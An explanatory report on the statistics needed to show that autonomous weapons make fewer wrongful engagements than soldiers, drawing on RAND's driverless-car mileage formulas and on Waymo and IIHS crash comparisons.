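# Could Evidence Ever Show That Autonomous Weapons Make Fewer Errors Than People? Road Miles and Combat Engagements Compared

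## What "fewer errors than a human" means for a weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Early examples include the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 to defend warships against incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Both attack targets that are military by nature. Better sensors and machine learning now let autonomous weapons attack a wider range of targets, in places where civilians live. Governments have discussed rules for more than ten years. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be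 legally binding.

One argument for allowing autonomous weapons is that they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. In a 2023 law article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that bias, fear, anger and fatigue distort what soldiers perceive and decide, so it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the laws of war better than people do. A testable version of this claim is that an autonomous weapon would wrongly attack people less often than soldiers doing the same task.

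People usually compare autonomous weapons to driverless cars, where software also takes over a dangerous task that people perform imperfectly and a mistake can kill a bystander. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI-enabled weapons to have the same reliability problems as the cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden faults that only real-world testing uncovers. The mile is a convenient unit for measuring driving, but two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that it might take billions of miles to show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. For weapons, it is hard even to choose what to count.

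### The weapon, the engagement and the wrongful engagement

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The US definition, which Human Rights Watch (2023) traced from the Pentagon's 2012 directive to its 2023 revision, covers a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention". The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) also includes identification, requiring that the weapon "identify, select, and engage" its target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

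The same hardware can count as an autonomous weapon in one use and not in another, which matters for anyone keeping a tally. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of Anduril, its maker, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Flown that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only what an operator has selected, and its record is weak evidence of how the same drone would perform without the operator.

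An engagement is one decision to attack a particular target that is then carried out. The number of engagements can differ from the number of launches. A Harpy that finds no radar, or breaks off because the radar has stopped transmitting, has been launched without an engagement, while launching one swarm may lead to twenty.

A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that was not a legitimate target, such as a civilian or a friendly aircraft. Civilian deaths near a lawful target do not make an engagement wrongful. They raise the separate legal question of proportionality, which is whether the expected harm was excessive for the military gain. The definition also differs from the Pentagon's concern with failures that lead to "unintended engagements", a phrase the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the 2012 directive. An operator who mistakes a bus for an army truck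 and destroys it intended the engagement, but it is still wrongful. A shot at an inflatable decoy tank wastes a munition but hits no civilian, and whoever keeps the tally has to decide how to count it before seeing the results.

### Factual errors and unreasonable decisions

A statistician counts an error whenever the target was in fact a civilian, whereas a court asks whether the attacker should reasonably have known. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The word "feasible" leaves room for honest mistakes. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeal judges based the test on what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object from the information available, as the law professor Aurel Sari explains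 in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

So a factual error can be reasonable. An unreasonable decision can also produce no factual error, as when a soldier fires at a figure in a doorway without checking and the figure turns out to be a combatant. An error count would not include that shot. If soldiers fire this way in a district that civilians have already left, they will record no errors. A low error count may therefore reflect careful targeting or merely an area with few civilians to hit.

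A recent strike shows how far apart the two questions are. The Pentagon announced in 2026 that it was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the attackers had picked out the school building as their target, it goes into the statistics as one wrongful engagement, whatever the investigators conclude about the people who planned the strike. A court would want to know what those people had in front of them and what further checks they could have made. If the weapon was aimed at the base and went astray, the target was legitimate and the children's deaths do not enter this particular count at all. (An error rate is a narrow measure of harm.)

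With an autonomous weapon, it is unclear which decision a court should examine. A soldier forms a belief about a particular target and fires at it. The operator of an autonomous weapon forms a belief about a category, such as mobile rocket launchers, and the weapon later picks out the individual object. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that nobody can complete the duty to verify at activation, because the duty applies to a particular object and there isn't one yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object the sensor detects is a rocket launcher. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds instead that people must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike that may follow will be lawful. Depending on who is right, the unreasonable decision would lie either with the operator who activated the weapon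 or somewhere in its design and its matching of objects to the target category. Comparing how often soldiers and autonomous weapons produce unreasonable decisions would therefore mean comparing two different kinds of decision. Factual errors are at least the same thing in both cases, which is a good reason to count them, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of lawfulness. Heller's claim is about compliance with the law, so an error count is not enough to support it.

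### Errors per what?

A weapon's error rate is the number of wrongful engagements divided by the number of all engagements. The denominator is the exposure, the amount of activity over which errors are counted. For cars, exposure is measured in miles, which a car accumulates whether or not it meets a hazard. An engagement, however, is counted only when the weapon fires, so the weapon's settings help determine the denominator of its own error rate.

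A weapon that never fires never attacks a civilian. Less extreme forms of restraint exist as policy. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a system that cannot keep within its set limits must end the engagement or seek the operator's input. Sari discusses a similar option, a weapon that disengages whenever an attack would raise legal questions beyond its abilities, and notes that this makes the weapon less useful. Such restraint is sensible, but it means that an error rate is not enough to judge a weapon. The legitimate targets it let go must also be counted, because a missed air-defence radar may help shoot down an aircraft the next day.

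The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In an invented case, a crew and a machine each watch roads for 100 hours, and the machine scans more vehicles and fires more often.

| | Crew | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles observed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Engagements | 50 | 400 |
| Wrongful engagements | 2 | 8 |
| Wrongful per 100 engagements | 4 | 2 |
| Wrongful per 1,000 vehicles observed | 2 | 1.6 |
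| Wrongful per 100 hours | 2 | 8 |

The machine makes half as many errors as the crew per engagement, slightly fewer per vehicle observed, and four times as many per hour. Which rate to use depends on the question. A commander deciding how far to trust a given shot needs the rate per engagement. A government estimating how many civilians will die in a month of operations needs the hourly rate, which is also the one that matters to people who live beside the road.

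Now suppose that 1,000 of the machine's 5,000 vehicles were military, and that it hit 392 of them and missed 608. Its operators then raise the confidence that a match must reach before the machine fires. On the same roads, it now fires 100 times, with one wrongful engagement. Its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, but it misses 901 military vehicles and is no better at telling a truck from a bus. A fair comparison with people has to hold the share of missed targets roughly equal or report it alongside the error rate.

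### What 300 clean trials show

The statistical terms are easier to learn from an example outside war. Suppose a pharmacy buys a machine to fill prescriptions. An error is a bag with the wrong medicine in it, and the exposure is the number of prescriptions filled. The human benchmark, written *h*, is the error rate of people doing the same task. For illustration, say the pharmacists get one prescription in 100 wrong, so *h* is 1%. The machine fills 300 prescriptions without a mistake. Is it better than the pharmacists?

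A machine that gets 300 prescriptions right in a row might have a true error rate of zero, or it might have an error rate of 1% and have been lucky. At 1%, it has a 0.99 probability of getting each prescription right, so its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At any higher error rate, the chance is smaller.

The upper confidence bound turns this reasoning into a number. It is the highest error rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95%. To find it after *n* error-free trials, look for the error rate *p* at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

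(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 300 clean trials it gives 3/300, or 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it holds above about 30 trials. They credited it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who asked in the title of a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

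Some calculations are stricter, such as the University of York's, which uses the error rate at which an error-free run has a 2.5% chance. That makes the bound about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% after 300 trials. In both versions, a single mistake raises the bound considerably. With one wrong bag in 300, the 95% bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

After 300 prescriptions without an error, the data do not yet exclude an error rate of one in 100, but that upper bound is not an estimate of the real rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious substitute for the real rate may backfire in later decisions based on it. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and equally hard. The pharmacy would learn much less from 300 prescriptions for the same tablet.

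Suppose the manager will declare the machine better than the pharmacists only if it fills all 300 prescriptions correctly. If its true error rate equals theirs, she will still declare it better 4.9% of the time. The accepted chance of this mistake is called the significance level, and it is usually 5%. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real improvement of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The manager's test falls short of that. A machine with half the pharmacists' error rate would pass only 22% of the time, and even one with a tenth of their error rate would fail about one time in four. Failing such a small test is therefore weak evidence that a machine is no better than people.

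The same reasoning applies to a weapon, with engagements in place of prescriptions. Three hundred attacks in a row on the right target, each reliably confirmed, would show only that the rate of wrongful engagements is below about 1%.

### Better than people, no worse than people, or below a limit

People who say a weapon is "as good as a soldier" may be making any of three claims, which need different amounts of evidence.

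The first is that the machine's error rate is lower than *h*, which statisticians check with a superiority test. The second is that its error rate is no more than a stated margin above *h*, which they check with a non-inferiority test. The third compares the machine's error rate with a fixed limit, such as one wrongful engagement in 10,000, and doesn't depend on human performance.

If *h* is 1% and the machine makes no errors, the pharmacy needs about 300 prescriptions to support the first claim. If it would accept a machine up to one percentage point worse than its staff, the bound only has to fall below 2%, which takes about 150. Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These figures assume *h* is known exactly, but a pharmacy can only estimate it, and the estimate would be less certain in a war.

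Doing better than people is also different from meeting a fixed limit on errors. If soldiers in some kind of night fighting wrongly attacked one target in ten, a machine that did so one time in twenty would be better than people, but a government might still find it intolerable. Where people hardly ever err, a machine could be worse than they are and still stay within any limit a regulator would think of setting. A common mistake is to run a superiority test, find no significant difference, and report that the machine is no worse than people. A very small trial will nearly always find no significant difference. To show that a machine is "no worse", researchers have to set the margin first and collect enough data to rule out anything beyond it.

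Heller makes the first claim, and insists on measuring machines against soldiers as they are, with their biases and fatigue, and not against the clear-headed soldier whom critics of these weapons tend to imagine. That seems right for a benchmark, since *h* has to be an observed rate. An army that wants autonomous weapons for speed, or to keep its own soldiers out of danger, could reasonably accept the second. Official texts come closest to the third, but they don't specify how many wrongful engagements in a thousand would be acceptable. In its draft of June 2026, the UN group asks that the functions by which a weapon selects and attacks targets be "adequately" reliable, and the Department of Defense requires "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions.

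## How many miles, and how many engagements, the formulas demand

The pharmacy needed about 300 error-free prescriptions because its benchmark was one error in 100. Road deaths per mile are nearly a million times rarer. In 2013, American traffic killed 32,719 people over almost 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used this rate as the human benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 RAND study. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths, and an earlier comparison could not establish whether the cars injured or killed fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would have been enough to tell, using short formulas that are not specific to cars.

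### Driving without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. Let R be the chance of getting through one mile without a death, which at the human rate is 99.9999989%. As with the pharmacy's clean run, confidence C that the fleet is no deadlier than people requires the chance of *n* miles without a death, Rⁿ, to fall to 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about −3 and the bottom is −0.0000000109, so *n* is 275 million miles, which is the rule of three again. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million. For more common events, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which the fleet could drive in two months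 and one month respectively.

Car makers already work with this rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces it in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by the limits of a driving system's design rather than by broken parts. According to the paper, the car fails if the hazardous event happens before the planned distance is complete. Its maker may not make up for the failure by driving further, because extending the test raises the chance of a false pass above 5%. The maker has to start a new test, after modifying the car if the event was serious enough.

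Starting again after each failure raises the chance that a machine passes by luck. Suppose a machine is exactly as error-prone as people and none of its modifications help. Each attempt has a 5% chance of a clean run, so after 14 attempts the machine is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Anyone judging a clean record therefore needs to know how many runs came before it.

Stopping the test early is no better. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that a test with 1/*p* samples may fail to distinguish a system with accident probability *p* from one that never has accidents. At the death rate of human drivers, 1/*p* is about 92 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would drive that far without killing anyone 37% of the time.

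### Measuring the rate

Real fleets will kill people now and then, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far a fleet must drive before its death rate can be estimated with reasonable precision. Random counts scatter by roughly their own square root. If a fleet has caused *x* deaths, the 95% interval around that count runs about 1.96√x either way, which as a share of the count is 1.96/√x. For an estimate within 20%, this share has to be 0.2, and so

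x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the imagined fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. The precision of the estimate depends only on the number of deaths, so a safer fleet would have to drive further to reach the same precision.

### Showing a 20% improvement

The claim that interests most people is that the machine is better, which calls for a superiority test. Kalra and Paddock take a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. With *h* for the human rate and *m* for the machine's, their formula is

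n = m × (1.645 / (h − m))²

The number 1.645 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. The formula gives just under 5 billion miles. Over that distance the fleet would cause about 43 deaths on average, compared with 54 for human drivers.

Forty-three is also about the highest count that still passes the test. A fleet that really is 20% better will therefore land above the threshold about as often as below it, and the test has a power of only 50%. After 5 billion miles of driving, whether a truly safer fleet could prove itself would come down to a coin toss. To raise the power to the usual 80%, Kalra and Paddock add a second number:

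n = m × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − m))²

For a fleet 20% better than human drivers, the required distance is 11.3 billion miles, which would take 100 cars 518 years. Over that distance, the fleet would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124, and a test would miss the difference by chance only one time in five. For a fleet only 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

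The formula has a small flaw. Both 1.645 and 0.842 multiply the scatter that belongs to the machine's own rate. But 1.645 is there to guard against the possibility that the machine is no better than people, and in that case its deaths would scatter as the human rate implies, which is more widely. The usual formula for this kind of test pairs each number with the rate it belongs to:

n = (1.645√h + 0.842√m)² / (h − m)²

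For the 20% improvement, the corrected version requires 13.2 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. Under RAND's version, a fleet exactly as deadly as people would pass about 6% of the time instead of 5%. The 13.2 billion figure and all the engagement figures below are this report's own calculations, not RAND's. The correction doesn't change RAND's conclusion about cars, but it grows with the size of the improvement. For a machine twice as good as people, it raises the requirement by more than 60%, so the engagement figures use the corrected version.

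### RAND's assumptions and its critics

Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that they framed the problem to get the fewest miles. Their largest simplification is to treat the human rate as known. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and police never learn of many crashes and injuries (one study estimated that they miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries). The rate also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 1.34 for 2022.

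A fleet with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles has a death rate 20% lower than that of drivers in 2013 but 35% lower than that of drivers in 2022. Using the 2022 rate in RAND's formula reduces the required distance from 11.3 billion miles to about 2.5 billion, even though the fleet's own death rate is the same.

RAND's assumed fleet of 100 cars affects only how long the driving would take. That was larger than any known fleet in 2016, but companies have since put far more cars on the road. A fleet of 10,000 would drive 11.3 billion miles in about five years.

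The formulas also assume that every mile carries the same risk and that a death on one mile does not change the chance of a death on the next. The website Driverless Future disputed both assumptions in September 2016, in a critique that calls the RAND argument untenable. It argues that RAND should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash may kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driving. Using the 32,166 fatal crashes in the United States in 2015, rather than the 35,091 deaths, it calculates that 291 million miles without a fatal crash are needed. The objection is correct, since two deaths in one car are not independent events, but it changes the required mileage by less than a tenth. Counting wrongful engagements avoids the problem for weapons, because a strike that kills thirty people at a wedding counts once.

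Its main and more serious objection is that a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably good at avoiding fatal ones too, and minor crashes are so common that a few million miles would settle the matter. By RAND's own figures, detecting a 20% improvement takes 65 million miles for reported crashes and 11 billion for deaths. But using minor crashes this way requires knowing how many of them occur for each fatal one when software is driving. Driverless Future concedes that this ratio will differ from the human one, but doubts that a car with few minor crashes would have many fatal ones. That expectation is reasonable but untested. A car could avoid nearly all parking scrapes and still fail to see a pedestrian at night, and it takes fatal crashes to find out whether it does.

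The critique also points out that a developer who finds a fault can correct it in every car at once, so the failure rate doesn't stay constant while the miles add up. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) raise the same difficulty in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and add that the RAND method ignores anything engineers know about a design before it reaches the road. They still think a constant rate is an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Updates probably make a fleet safer, but they also make the miles driven on last year's software weaker evidence about this year's.

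*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* disputes the goal, arguing that regulators need only be satisfied that a robot car is unlikely to be much worse than people, the standard they apply to newly licensed teenagers. Kalra and Paddock had themselves noted that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles.

### From miles to engagements

The formulas contain no trace of roads or cars. They relate an error rate to a number of opportunities for error, so engagements can replace miles, with *h* now the share of soldiers' engagements that are wrongful. If the machine is better by a fraction *d*, so that *m* = (1 − *d*)*h*, the corrected formula becomes

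n = (1.645 + 0.842√(1 − d))² / (d²h)

A 20% improvement takes about 144/*h* engagements and a 50% improvement about 20/*h*.

For a 90% improvement the formula is unreliable, because the machine will make hardly any errors and the square-root rule for scatter fails with such small counts. The exact Poisson calculation, which uses the actual probabilities of zero errors, one error and so on, is simple enough to use instead. A rule that allows no errors falls short of 80% power, as it did for the pharmacy's machine with a tenth of the staff's error rate. A rule that allows one error requires about 4.74/*h* engagements, the number at which soldiers would make one error or none only 5% of the time. Over that many engagements the machine would make about half an error on average and pass 92% of the time, which meets the 80% target.

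| Human error rate (*h*) | Error-free minimum | Machine 90% better | Machine 50% better | Machine 20% better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 47 | 200 | 1,440 |
| 1% | 299 | 470 | 2,000 | 14,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,700 | 20,000 | 144,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,000 | 200,000 | 1,440,000 |

The second column is the RAND calculation for a perfect record, and the other three are for 95% confidence and 80% power. All four columns assume that the human error rate is known, every engagement's outcome has been correctly confirmed, engagements are independent, and the weapon does not change during the count. The Poisson approximation suits rare events, so it is rough in the top row, where the error rate is one engagement in ten. With the binomial distribution, which allows each engagement at most one error, the top figure in the 20% column falls from 1,440 to about 1,300, and the one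 in the 50% column falls from 200 to a little over 180. From the second row down, the difference is 1% or less.

Down each column, the requirement grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in the human error rate, *h*. Rare errors are hard to count, which is the familiar half of the RAND result. Across each row, the requirement rises about thirtyfold between a machine that is 90% better than people and one that is 20% better. The formula squares the gap between machine and human, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of engagements required, while halving *h* only doubles it.

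A small improvement on a common error can therefore be harder to prove than a large improvement on a rare one. If soldiers erred in one engagement in ten, proving that a machine made 5% fewer errors would take about 22,000 engagements. Proving that a machine halves an error rate of one in 1,000 takes 20,000.

The number of engagements needed thus depends heavily on how much autonomous weapons are expected to reduce errors. If soldiers make one error in 100 engagements, 470 well-documented engagements could support the claim that machines would remove nine errors in ten. Supporting a more modest claim, that software makes 20% fewer errors because it doesn't tire, would take 14,400 engagements, and that many may never be available.

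An army can also easily plan for the wrong improvement, because it has to guess how good its machine is before it can decide how many engagements to record. Suppose it expects a 90% improvement on a human error rate of 1%, plans 474 engagements and allows one error. If the machine is only 50% better than soldiers, it will make 2.4 errors on average and pass 31% of the time. If it fails, the army would probably conclude that it had no evidence of improvement, even though the weapon halves the number of wrongful attacks.

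Showing that a machine errs more often than soldiers takes fewer engagements than showing that it errs less often, because a worse machine produces more errors to count. If soldiers err in 1% of engagements, about 900 engagements are enough to show that a machine errs twice as often, compared with 2,000 to show that it errs half as often, at the same 5% significance and 80% power.

### When someone has to measure the human rate too

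All these numbers treat *h* as given. Kalra and Paddock say that a two-sample test, which treats the human rate as uncertain too, would be more appropriate even for cars, and that it would need more failures and more miles. Two sets of errors now scatter, and the scatter of both blurs the comparison. If people and machine carry out the same number of engagements, each group needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (h + m) / (h − m)²

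If the human error rate *h* is unknown, the machine and the soldiers each need about 278/*h* engagements to show a 20% improvement, and 37/*h* to show a 50% improvement. At a human rate of 1%, that is 27,800 engagements each for a 20% improvement and 3,700 each for a 50% improvement. If *h* were known, the machine would need only 14,400 engagements to show a 20% improvement, and the soldiers would need none. Not knowing *h* therefore nearly quadruples the total number of observations.

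The comparison between the invented crew (2 wrongful engagements in 50) and machine (8 in 400) is too small to settle much. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) sets out a simple way to test such a difference. If both had the same underlying error rate, each of the ten errors would have had a 400/450 chance of being the machine's, because the machine carried out 400 of the 450 engagements. The machine would then make eight or fewer of the ten errors 31% of the time by chance, so the result is almost no evidence that its error rate is lower.

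Using the crew's 4% as the benchmark and collecting more data only on the machine would not help either. With two errors in 50, the 95% interval for the crew's true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If the true rate is 14%, about 150 machine engagements could show that the machine halves it. If it is 0.5%, showing the same would take about 4,000. An army that plans its trial around the 4% figure will record about 500, without being able to tell whether that is too many or too few.

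This is mostly not a problem for cars, because so many people drive. With 32,719 deaths in a year, chance alone leaves the human rate uncertain by only about half a percent, and the doubts that Kalra and Paddock raise are mainly about what the police fail to record and how driving changes. With that much human data, the machine needs roughly as many miles as it would if *h* were known. An army could gain the same advantage only by confirming the outcomes of a very large number of its own soldiers' engagements, of the kind that the machine will take over. For example, a human error rate from daylight attacks on tanks can't serve as the benchmark for a machine that hunts vehicles at night.

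## What counting crashes has shown about driverless cars

In 2016, Google's test fleet had too few miles, 1.3 million, to judge its safety. The fleet grew into Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than ten American cities. According to Waymo's own safety page, last updated in September 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

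Waymo estimates how many crashes of each kind average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and readers can calculate the crash totals from these two figures.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
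| Airbag deployment | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain a gap of 3 serious crashes against 58. The reduction has also held over more miles, with Waymo (2026) reporting 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles. The count of three is provisional, though, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and lists a crash as "unknown" until it has the report. Recent crashes may still raise the count, but even ten serious crashes would be a reduction of more than 80%.

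The benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo chose it to measure the cars' effect on traffic as it is, much as Heller wants to compare machines with soldiers as they are. Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody knows how many miles those people drive.

The counts also include crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's own reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them someone else had run into the Waymo, and in 48 of those the other vehicle hit it from behind. Better software could therefore do little to prevent most of the crashes Waymos still have.

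### An outside count

Waymo supplied the mileage, crash reports and analysis behind its figures, and critics have called for more independent evaluations, according to Quartz. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, provided one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars covered from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years.

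The main difficulty in comparing crash counts was that companies and people report different things. Since June 2021 an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required operators of automated cars to report crashes, as NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) explains. Until 2025 the order covered even trivial contact. If a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park, that counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than $1,000 in damage, and they often don't report even those.

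Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all the operators, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. That left 736. For each of these, they read the written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally didn't. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the "maybe" cases together with the "yes" cases, which raises the cars' crash count. Of the 736, 159 (22%) met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

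The benchmark for human drivers uses police records from California, Arizona and Texas. It excludes crashes and miles on freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, but that result is nearly worthless because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which people would have had 1.9.

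The method's weak point is that the operators write the accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the federal reports by a similar rule. The model rejected 47% of the crashes whose reports named a police agency, nearly always because the written account never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues found a milder form of the problem, as police had been involved in 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report. If that share applied to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they set aside, about 49 would have to be counted again, and the reduction would shrink from 68% to 44%. The reduction would disappear only if nearly half of the 308 were counted again.

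The choice of human benchmark matters at least as much. Waymo and the institute both worked carefully from police records of human crashes, but for San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is about 1.3. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that police never hear about, and it gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The institute adds nothing for missing reports, and its benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

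Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers under either benchmark. Across all cities, the higher of Waymo's two injury crash rates is 0.67 per million miles, and the lower of the two human rates is 1.49. Even this comparison, the least favourable to the cars, gives them 55% fewer injury crashes. If the improvement had been only 20%, a disagreement this large over the benchmark would have left the result in doubt, however many miles the cars had driven.

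### Why the answer came early

Waymo has driven about 2% of the 11.3 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a 20% improvement. The number of miles needed falls steeply as the improvement grows. The table applies the previous section's formulas to Waymo's human benchmarks, at 5% significance and 80% power. The last column uses the exact Poisson calculation.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles to show a 20% improvement | Miles to show the improvement Waymo reports |
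| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 38 million | 1.7 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 670 million | 14 million |

Waymo's cars are so much better than people at avoiding serious crashes that 14 million miles were enough to show the difference reliably. If they had been only 20% better, even 271 million miles would be too few.

RAND's estimate of billions of miles also applied only to deaths. For injuries, RAND estimated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement, according to a table reproduced in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). Waymo has already driven more than that.

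The fleet also grew. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as far as RAND's 100 imagined cars would have. In November 2026 the company recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Each Waymo car covers only about a fifth as many miles as one of RAND's cars, which never stopped to charge or to wait for a passenger. More than four-fifths of Waymo's miles date from 2025 and 2026. The company pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them by version would weaken the test.

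### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's main question, whether the cars kill fewer people, is still open. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if no one had died, those miles would have fallen just short of the 275 million that the error-free rule requires.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a tally by the law firm Hastings and Hastings, lists a fatal high-speed collision in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved several vehicles, including a Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix. According to Waymo, as reported in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), the motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and less than a second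 later another car struck the rider and drove off. The Waymo had no passengers, according to the crash report on file with NHTSA.

These are probably the two deaths that *Robotaxi services compete on price and safety records* cites from federal records of 1,429 incidents involving Waymo vehicles since 2021. A later death, in Dallas in August 2026, is outside the five areas and the period that Waymo's count covers. In that crash, another car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

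Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result, but a rough comparison is possible. Teoh and colleagues counted each driver's involvement in a fatal crash and found 4,895 involvements over the 222 billion human miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's distance. RAND's rate, which is half as high, is a poorer benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed, whereas the Waymo tally counts crashes in which one of its cars took part. If two human drivers collide and one dies, RAND's method counts one death, while Teoh and colleagues' method counts two involvements.

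Two fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to have six suggest that the cars are about a third as likely to be involved in one. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The figure is 43% using RAND's national rate, so the evidence looks strong or negligible depending on the benchmark. The local benchmark is clearly better, although it stops in 2024, leaves out Atlanta and covers whole urban areas instead of just the districts where Waymo drives. The count of two may also be too low, since the federal tally may have ended before June 2026.

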